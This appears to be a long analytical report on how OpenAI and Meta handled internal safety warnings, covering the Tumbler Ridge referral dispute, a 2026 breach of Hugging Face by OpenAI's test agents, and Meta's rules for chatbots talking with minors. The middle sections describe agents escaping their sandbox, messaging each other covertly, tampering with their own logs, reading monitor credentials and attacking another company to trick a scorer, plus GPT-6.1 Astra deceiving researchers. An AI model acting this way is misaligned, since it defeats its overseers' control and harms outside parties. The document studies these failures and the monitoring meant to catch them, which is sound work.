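Human review raises the odds that a flagged person is planning an attack from about one in 1,100 to one in 15. Loosening the standard then catches four more planners and sends the police to 1,000 more harmless people, or 250 for each extra planner. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm a visit does and how often the police can prevent an attack once they know of it. A company can only estimate the last three columns of such a table, because it seldom learns which flagged people were planning an attack.

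The arithmetic is a strong argument against reporting every flag automatically, but a much weaker one against reporting this account, which software had picked out and some of the people who reviewed it considered dangerous. No company could have a dozen employees debate each of 50,000 flags, so a case that gets such a debate is unusual.

Short of an emergency call, OpenAI could also have asked outside specialists to assess the conversations, or given the police the information without claiming that an attack was near. Officers might have known things about Van Rootselaar that the company did not. British Columbia says in its complaint that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". Nobody can now establish this, because the police never had the chance to decide what to do with the information.

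Banning Van Rootselaar was a poor substitute for reporting her to the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had named her. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports the company's explanation that she evaded its systems for keeping out banned users. OpenAI had therefore lost track of someone some of its staff thought was dangerous, and nobody outside the company knew to look for her.

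The parties dispute what ChatGPT did after the ban. Stacey's complaint alleges that it advised the attacker to present violent prompts as fiction to get round the safeguards, and that it sent its last message on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about updates in autumn 2025 and then cut her use by more than 90 per cent. The refusals may help OpenAI defend the chatbot's conduct, but they do not help its case on escalation, because hundreds of refusals to one person are a sign that somebody should look at the account.

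### After the shooting

The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. British Columbia officials say the company did not mention the earlier flag when they met on 11 February, and asked to be put in touch with the RCMP only the next day, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*. If OpenAI needed an introduction in February 2026, it probably had no established contact in June 2025 either, and calling the police would have been harder than it sounds.

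The *Journal* published its report on 20 February. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa the following Tuesday and afterwards called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes if the company did not do so very quickly.

Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for referral and would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. The company also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess flagged cases, set up a direct point of contact with the RCMP and promised to get better at detecting users who return after a ban.

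Altman apologised in an open letter to the town dated 23 April. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", but did not mention that employees had recommended doing so. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI's commitments did not go far enough.

The new threshold is hard to check from outside. Bond reports that in April OpenAI published a description of its safety policies, which said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is almost the same rule that the company had cited to explain its silence, with the words "serious physical" removed. The main change seems to be in how staff interpret the rule, since they no longer need a target, means and timing. OpenAI could return to the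 old interpretation without changing the published policy. To tell whether the revision changed decisions, outsiders would need the number of referrals before and after February 2026, and what the police found in each case.

The law did not hold OpenAI to its promise in the months after the shooting either. The Next Web reported in late April that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they found, and that the federal government had not introduced one. A federal task force was reviewing the question, with preliminary recommendations due by the summer. Eby wanted a single national threshold for reporting. British Columbia's lawsuit could have a similar effect, since the province is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only the people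 who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems.

### What moved the threshold

The dates strongly suggest that the deaths and the publicity caused OpenAI to revise its criteria. Employees raised their concern in June 2025, and the company announced no change for the next eight months. It announced one 16 days after the shooting, six days after the *Journal*'s report and two days after a meeting at which ministers threatened to act. O'Leary attributed the change to the company's "continued learnings". A draft of the new criteria from before 10 February would support this explanation, but OpenAI has not made one public.

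The employees' concern had no visible effect on the decision about the account. The ban is weak evidence of an effect, because OpenAI banned the user for breaking its rules on violent content and would probably have done so even if nobody had suggested calling the police.

The staff's concern later had an effect through the press. If people had not described the dispute to the *Journal*, Canadian ministers might have learned only that the killer had once used ChatGPT. Instead, they learned that OpenAI's own staff had seen a danger and asked for a report to the police, which made it much harder for the company to defend the old threshold as the best anyone could have done.

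## The Hugging Face breach: warnings inside OpenAI before July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, and two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring some months before the breach. The breach is better documented publicly than the Tumbler Ridge dispute because OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August. The company dated many of the agents' actions to the minute. It wrote much less about what its staff knew and decided, but enough for readers to trace how far each warning got.

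The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to learn what a model could do without them. It relies on the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

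### Where each signal stopped

| Date in 2026 | Who saw the signal | What they decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | Nothing that OpenAI has reported | The activity continued |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Advised that the test need not stop | The test continued |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the affected service offline and rebuilt it | Tests resumed on 7 July |
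| 19 July | Incident responders | Stopped the tests | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission. For two weeks they had also been leaving one another messages on an internal service that supplies software packages. An internal team noticed both at about that time. OpenAI does not say which team it was, whom the team told, how serious it thought the matter was, or whether it could have halted the training. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know what the team had noticed, probably because someone failed to record or escalate it.

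This may have been the most valuable of the warnings, because OpenAI was still training the research model. The company later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Stopping the training in May to fix these faults might have changed how the model behaved in July. By late June, stopping the test would have interrupted an agent that had already learned this behaviour.

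Outsiders could see some of this behaviour too. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that agents posted messages on a public wiki and that its administrator was deleting their pages by 19 June. OpenAI later acknowledged this as misalignment, meaning that a model pursued aims or used methods its developers did not intend. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the wiki in June.

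On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. The responders who investigated traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff had diagnosed the problem largely correctly, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

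OpenAI does not give their reasons or name whoever received the advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to behave like attackers, so activity that looks hostile has an innocent explanation. A security engineer who fears an outside intruder, then finds that the traffic comes from the company's own test, may consider the alert explained. That conclusion would have been sensible if the sandbox had been working, but the responders had just found agents doing something it was supposed to prevent.

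Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before this advice, and responders did not discover the access until 5 July. A pause on 27 June would have delayed the test, but it would also have given responders time to look.

OpenAI did stop another internal model in a similar situation. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model kept probing its environment after it ran into restrictions. OpenAI halted staff access, studied what had happened, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored limited access. That model was in a limited rollout that staff were already monitoring for misbehaviour. The responders on 27 June had an alert from a security tool, and security staff had no particular reason to ask what the alert implied about the model.

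The third signal was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the package service. An alert the next day led responders to the unauthorised administrator access. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by the early hours of 6 July. They also reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The alert clearly caused this fast and competent response to a security fault, but the response left the models and the tests as they were. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are in UTC).

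According to the technical report, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains this by contrasting those leaders with the team that had noticed the activity in May. This explanation leaves out the incident responders of 27 June, who had identified the message board eight days earlier.

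Those responders may never have written down what they had found. They may have recorded it in a ticket that nobody opened on 5 July, or the leaders may have read the ticket without seeing why it mattered. The first failure calls for better records, the second for a search for earlier alerts whenever an incident opens, and the third for including someone who understands how models behave. OpenAI could tell from its tickets which of these happened, but it has not published them. It also does not say who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person had checked.

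Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the technical report showed that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. "Failed to act on" fits better than "missed", because somebody at OpenAI saw all three signals when they appeared, but the company acted on only one of them.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

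The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned agents gaining access to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its breach.

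By then the breach was a week old. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test, who were probably best placed to recognise that the agents had strayed from it.

The decision to stop the tests on 19 July is good evidence that an internal alert can change what OpenAI does. Responders made it before anyone had connected the activity to Hugging Face, so embarrassment over that breach cannot explain it. The main difference from the decision of 27 June was that the agents now threatened OpenAI's own systems.

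The wider shutdown took longer. OpenAI reported that it had closed down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, and it stopped training the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July staff found one more version of the model still running and shut it down.

### The emails to executives

The technical report does not mention a warning that had gone to the top of the company. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could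 come out on time.

The journalists saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than a recollection. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a passage in which they said that OpenAI introduced no additional security protocols. The employees did get an answer, although the article describes them as ignored. Their warning reached people with the power to act on it, who turned it down.

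The employees were also right about the gap in monitoring that let the July activity go unnoticed. OpenAI had long used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misconduct. The company said in August that it had concentrated this monitoring on coding agents used by staff, rather than on research workloads such as the tests.

The executives' decision had some justification. Tests like ExploitGym are themselves a safety measure, and delaying them also delays the discovery that a model is dangerous. Monitoring also takes computing power, and in August OpenAI said it was devoting significantly more to it. But the executives reportedly cited the release date, which has no bearing on the research model behind most of the breach, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. Addressing the employees' concern also didn't require a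 long halt. OpenAI had extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests of its frontier models by 26 August, about five weeks after it discovered the breach. The work might have taken longer in the spring, without the whole company's attention, but the executives had months.

It is not publicly known which executives replied. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman is not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the article, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In the same account, independent security researchers complain that OpenAI at first dismissed their reports of flaws that exposed staff messages and users' chats.

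OpenAI responded publicly that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues, according to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times included when it republished the article. As summarised, the response neither confirms nor disputes what the executives wrote.

The dates of the emails matter because, if the executives replied before 26 May, they were rejecting a worry about what might happen. If they replied later, agents had already got out, and the executives were declining to improve monitoring when another part of the company had seen why it was needed. The description "months before" the breach fits either case, though the first is likelier. A Senate investigation into the breach, mentioned in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), could obtain the full messages.

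Five other former employees have since said that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They spoke after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Their accounts are weaker evidence than the emails because they are memories offered after an embarrassing discovery, and they do not concern the monitoring of models.

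### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them access to staff and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning.

These records allowed the investigators to reconstruct in detail what the agents did and why. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them later took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, based on the agents' reasoning, their most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.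 They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The GPT-5.6 Sol model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

A log of actions alone would have shown that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of its motives, because a model can leave things out, but these models wrote quite openly about cheating. OpenAI needed to know the motive to choose a remedy, because agents that attack a company to cheat on a test call for better-designed tests and training as well as stronger containment.

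The investigators could say almost nothing about OpenAI's staff. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They did not see the technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, after the team's observation in May, the advice of 27 June and the response of 5 July.

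Independent evidence therefore covers what the agents did in the week of the breach, but only OpenAI has given an account of who saw the earlier warnings. The company's closing table of key events dates dozens of the agents' actions to the minute, but has no entry for the team that noticed them in May or for the alert of 27 June, which appear only in the text. A reader relying on the table would think that nobody had noticed anything before 5 July. Staff could fill in more of this history, though Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has since fired three safety researchers who were involved in the investigation.

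### Records that the system can reach

Agents tampered with some of the records of their own work. An audit trail that a system can alter is no longer independent evidence of what the system did. Accountants have a similar rule that whoever handles the money should not also keep the only ledger.

The main records appear to have survived. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors and graders, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original source of the transcripts. But both could report only the changes they noticed, and they could have missed a skilful alteration. The investigators' assurance also covers only the period up to 13 July.

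More worryingly, OpenAI lists credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool among the secrets that agents read on 19 July. The company relied on this tool to detect the agents, and the tool had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier that day. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the credentials, which may not have been enough to silence the tool.

The best protection against this was Hugging Face's own records, which OpenAI did not hold. Hugging Face's investigators had independently found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account that OpenAI had traced, and the findings matched when the two companies compared notes. Agents that wanted to hide the breach would have had to alter both companies' logs consistently. The responders of 5 July also deserve credit for preserving the old service's storage before they rebuilt it. The rebuild wiped the agents'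 message board from the live system, and without a copy the events of May and June would have been much harder to reconstruct.

Staff records, such as the ticket from 27 June, need the same care. No agent had a motive to delete that ticket, but a company under investigation might not want outsiders to read it. An outside reviewer with access to such tickets could check OpenAI's account of who knew what, as METR and Redwood checked the agents' behaviour.

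### The new escalation protocol

OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. This is a persuasive explanation of what happened on 27 June, when security staff handled the alert as a security matter and found no intruder. The company is therefore adding what it calls a misalignment escalation and response protocol to its plan for AI safety incidents.

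The protocol will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, rank them by severity and set a response for each level. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumventing another company's security. OpenAI aims for automated monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which should happen within about an hour of detection.

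OpenAI also promised that the protocol would clarify who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. As of August, it had not published this information. It was still developing the severity levels and building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds to a page.

As written, these rules address each of the earlier failures. The protocol covers problems that employees notice as well as those that software detects, so the team in May would have had somewhere to report. Unauthorised coordination would have been a reason to escalate on 27 June, whatever had caused the alert. A named person would have had to approve the 7 July restart, and people tend to ask more questions when their name is on an approval.

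The responders of 27 June thought the alert was real but had a harmless explanation. A tired engineer could still dismiss a similar alert as a "false positive" by reasoning that the agents were only doing their test. The severity levels should prevent this if they apply regardless of the explanation once agents have crossed a boundary, but the mistake remains possible if they leave room for judgement about intent.

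### Would better monitoring have prevented the breach?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The dates make this plausible, since there was plenty to detect beforehand. Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours after regaining internet access and about 60 hours after setting up a new message board.

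A day's notice would also have been enough time to act. If staff had been paged 24 hours before the breach and had taken the full 30 minutes to consider the page, they would still have had more than 23 hours to stop the tests.

The claim is hard to verify because OpenAI has not published the exercise behind it. The company says that when it reviewed old training and test runs, it used lessons from the incident to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the monitor now in use has the same improvements, it would be expected to do well on the July transcripts, because those improvements drew on the same incident. A fairer test would use a different incident and also count false alarms, since engineers who are woken by them every night soon learn to clear alerts quickly.

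A more basic problem is that OpenAI had already received a longer warning, the alert of 27 June, 14 days before the breach. The people it reached understood much of what it meant. If two weeks' notice did not stop the tests, one day's notice might not have either. Since June, stopping has become the default after a page. The monitoring claim is credible only in combination with that rule, but OpenAI presents it as a claim about monitoring alone.

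The same applies to the employees' emails. If executives had agreed to better monitoring in the spring, the monitors would probably have produced more alerts like the one of 27 June, and the same responders might have judged them the same way. Better monitoring would still have made a stop more likely, because it would have sent the alerts to researchers as well as security staff and shown them what the agents were planning.

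### What OpenAI has halted since August

The first publicly known test of the new arrangements came on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot and the automatic stop failed. The 30-minute rule required the run to end within that time unless staff could dismiss the alert, but it continued for about two hours past the limit. The decision to stop had in effect been made in advance, so the delay came in carrying it out, whereas in June the warning had got no further than the decision stage.

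An alert under the new system did halt a training run, though late. OpenAI also responded much more cautiously than it had in July, when tests resumed within three days of the outage on 4 July. In September, the pause covered evaluations and tool use as well as training, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned a new run, with further alignment work, to replace the model it had abandoned.

Outside pressure may explain part of this caution. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for the same. A company facing less scrutiny might have repaired the network filter and continued its other runs. OpenAI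 said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

It is also unclear whether the new monitoring catches everything. Kahn relays a finding by Transluce, an independent research organisation, that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. The company has acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents acted without permission, including one in June on an Australian government health-statistics website, which it did not report to the Australian authorities until September. These earlier incidents predate the protocol, so they are little evidence of how well it works, but they show how much the old arrangements let through.

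That month, after internal testing, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the decision as a delay and as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up.

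OpenAI cancelled this release after internal findings, which it did not do with GPT-4o in April 2025. Because this was a decision about a launch, it does not show that the escalation protocol works. In 2025 the testers had only a feeling that something was off, and OpenAI had not recently lost control of its agents. In September 2026 the testers had specific examples of deception, and the company had just paused its training for the second time in three months. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these differences contributed to the cancellation. A test report dated before 20 September that recommended against release would suggest that the findings were enough by themselves.

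OpenAI has not published how often its monitors have paged staff since August, how often those alerts led to a pause, or how often staff dismissed an alert within 30 minutes. The dismissed alerts would be especially informative, because the alert of 27 June would have been among them. A reviewer could compare a sample of dismissals with what the agents did next and estimate how often staff were wrong.

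## Meta's chatbots and minors: internal objections in court records

OpenAI has kept private most of the messages and tickets that would show who rejected its employees' warnings and why. Some of Meta's internal emails became public in January 2026, after New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company over child safety and obtained them. In these emails, Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots involving minors. The emails name some of the people who objected and give second- or third-hand accounts of what Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided.

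### The rules Meta approved

The public learned of Meta's written rules for its chatbots in August 2025, when Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to judge which replies were acceptable when building and training the chatbots. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. One reply listed as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old.

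The rules did bar chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that it was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company deleted the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the updated rules, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted text.

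In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Markey complained that the company had not revised the standards until Reuters made them public. Meta acted slightly earlier, when it received the reporter's questions, but the prompt still came from outside the company. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. The passages stayed in the standards for about four months after that story, until Reuters asked about the rules themselves.

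### What the safety staff asked for

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages in the New Mexico filing. Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors".

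Zuckerberg seems to have accepted at least that objection. In a message from February 2024, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing relayed Zuckerberg's view that adults should not use under-18 characters for romance. He also thought companions should not have sexually explicit conversations, at least with younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted rules that were "less restrictive than proposed" and presented in terms of "choice and non-censorship", and he wanted to let adults have racier conversations.

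Staff asked for parental controls but did not get them. In March 2024 an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, "stating Mark decision". Messages from that month also describe work on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked "Is that really what we want these products to be known for" and predicted a public backlash.

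New Mexico argues that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the state was "cherry-picking documents", and that even these showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and romantic chatbots that play underage characters for adults. The two sides are partly talking about different decisions, and the messages support Meta on the underage characters.

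The documents also support the state on parental controls, though less firmly. The employee was relaying what the AI group's leaders had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and managers sometimes use a chief executive's name to end an argument. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited.

The messages are also much better evidence of the objections than of the reasons for rejecting them. Choice and non-censorship could explain looser rules for adults, but they are a poor explanation for refusing parental controls, since optional controls give families more choice. Meta may have had a better reason, such as the cost of building the controls or a plan to add them later, but the messages Reuters quoted don't include one. It is also hard to judge how far Zuckerberg departed from his staff's advice on 20 February without seeing the proposal he wanted to loosen.

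Even the decision that went the safety staff's way did not work in practice. The *Journal* found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters. If the February message is accurate, the decision-maker heard Sinha's concern and agreed with it, but Meta did not carry out the decision properly.

Meta's own tests showed the same weakness. According to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke content policies up to 67 per cent of the time. The tests show that Meta had measured how often its chatbots could break its rules, though 67 per cent is the highest figure and does not describe their usual behaviour.

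### How a review came to approve the passages

Companies have lawyers and ethicists review chatbot rules to keep passages like these from taking effect. The most innocent explanation for their approval is that nobody read them closely. Approval by several teams offers less protection than it seems to if each team assumes another has checked the difficult parts of a long document. Suppose three teams each have an even chance of noticing a harmful passage. The chance that all three miss it is one in eight when they read it independently, but one in two when two of them rely on the first.

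Stone's word "erroneous" fits this explanation, but the 2024 messages make it less convincing. Staff were developing romance chatbots for under-18s at the time, and Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Rules that allowed romance but banned sexual descriptions would have put much the same policy in writing. The example of the eight-year-old goes well beyond anything in those messages and may have been a real mistake.

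Reviewers who knew what the company's leaders wanted may therefore have treated romance with minors as settled and discussed only what the limits should be. A committee can miss a problem this way even if every member reads every page. To object, the reviewers would have had to reopen a decision made by people senior to them, and a request to approve a list of examples is not an obvious occasion for that. This explanation is more likely if they signed after February 2024, so the date of the approval would help to test it.

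The approval probably also made later objections harder. A contractor uneasy about a romantic reply to a child could look it up and find it listed as acceptable. To object, the contractor would have had to argue that the legal department and the chief ethicist were wrong. Without a written rule, the same person might have just marked the reply as bad.

### What each change followed

Meta eventually made several changes that its safety staff would probably have welcomed in 2024.

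| What Meta did | When | Time since staff objected | Nearest outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the passages on romance with children | August 2025 | About 19 months | Questions from Reuters that month |
| Retrained chatbots to avoid some subjects with teenagers | After the August report | At least 19 months | Press coverage and a backlash in Congress |
| Announced parental controls | 17 October 2025 | About 19 months | A court dispute over chatbot records |
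| Announced a suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters | 23 January 2026 | About 24 months | Two trials and the release of the messages |

The deletion has the clearest cause, because Meta said it removed the passages after questions from Reuters. Stone also said the company was revising the document, so an earlier draft without the passages may exist. If so, Meta would have an interest in producing it.

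Meta then retrained the chatbots. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* says the earlier changes were meant to stop teenagers discussing self-harm, disordered eating and suicide with the chatbots. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* presents the new rules as a response to criticism. Nothing in the public record suggests that Meta had scheduled them before August.

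The cause of the parental controls is harder to identify. Fortune (2025) reported that from early 2026 parents would be able to turn off their children's private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see what subjects their children discussed. Meta announced the controls a week after asking the New Mexico court not to make it hand over chatbot records. The lawsuit may have influenced the timing, but so may the criticism since August, and such controls take longer than a week to build.

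The staff's request had not been enough by itself, since Meta had turned it down in March 2024. The controls announced in October also fell short of that request. Employees had wanted parents to be able to turn generative AI off, but the new controls left Meta's general assistant available to teenagers.

In January, Meta went further than it had planned in October. Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026) quotes the company's statement that teenagers would lose access to the characters "until the updated experience is ready". The suspension also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers.

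The stated reason does not explain the timing. Teenagers had been using the characters without parental controls for about two years, and Meta had let them continue when it announced the controls in October. Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) noted that the suspension came the week before Meta was due to face a separate trial with other technology companies. The staff's messages became public on 26 January, three days after Meta announced the suspension, and the New Mexico trial began a week later, on 2 February.

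Meta had handed those messages over, so it knew what jurors and reporters might soon read. The lawsuit is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the suspension. An internal plan from the autumn that set a January date for the suspension would suggest another cause.

### The verdict and the order on chatbots

In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and the penalties, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, came to $375 million. A second phase, before a judge alone, ended on 6 August with the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million to address it.

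Most of the case concerned how Facebook and Instagram recommend accounts and hold teenagers' attention. The judgment discusses chatbots in a few paragraphs, which contain no finding about who rejected the safety staff's advice in 2024. The judge did reject one of Meta's defences, concluding that Meta should have expected teenagers to misuse the chatbots. Meta had argued at length that teenagers work hard to get round its safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use the chatbots as intended.

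He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate such interactions with a minor. The second requirement is close to what Sinha and Davis had wanted two years and seven months earlier, and to what Zuckerberg had reportedly accepted. Unlike an internal decision, a court order carries a penalty for non-compliance.

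The order may take a long time to have any effect. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and said it would appeal. Torrez told Source NM that an appeal could take "months, if not years". The order runs for five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

The judge also refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor, because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure. Meta will instead report on its own compliance every six months. The state can go back to court if it thinks Meta has not complied, but it will have to find the evidence.

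### Disclosure as a form of audit

Torrez obtained the messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. This gave outsiders a kind of audit, more revealing than one a company would usually commission, because it produced messages that employees wrote at the time.

Sinha's objection became public partly by luck, and might still be private if no suit had been under way. New Mexico had sued in December 2023, before the companions were released, over recommendation algorithms and sexual predators, so it had to argue that chatbot records belonged in the case. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Meta called producing the records "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial, and that the state won the argument at a hearing on 7 November.

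Lawyers in discovery also choose documents differently from auditors. An auditor would sample safety recommendations, including those that Meta accepted without argument, and count how many changed a decision. A state's lawyers look for messages that help prove their case, as they are supposed to. Stone's complaint about cherry-picking is therefore a fair warning against judging all of Meta's decisions by these few, but a weaker answer to what the messages record about these particular decisions. Meta holds the rest of the correspondence and could release the proposal that went to the February meeting, or any document that gives the reason for refusing parental controls.

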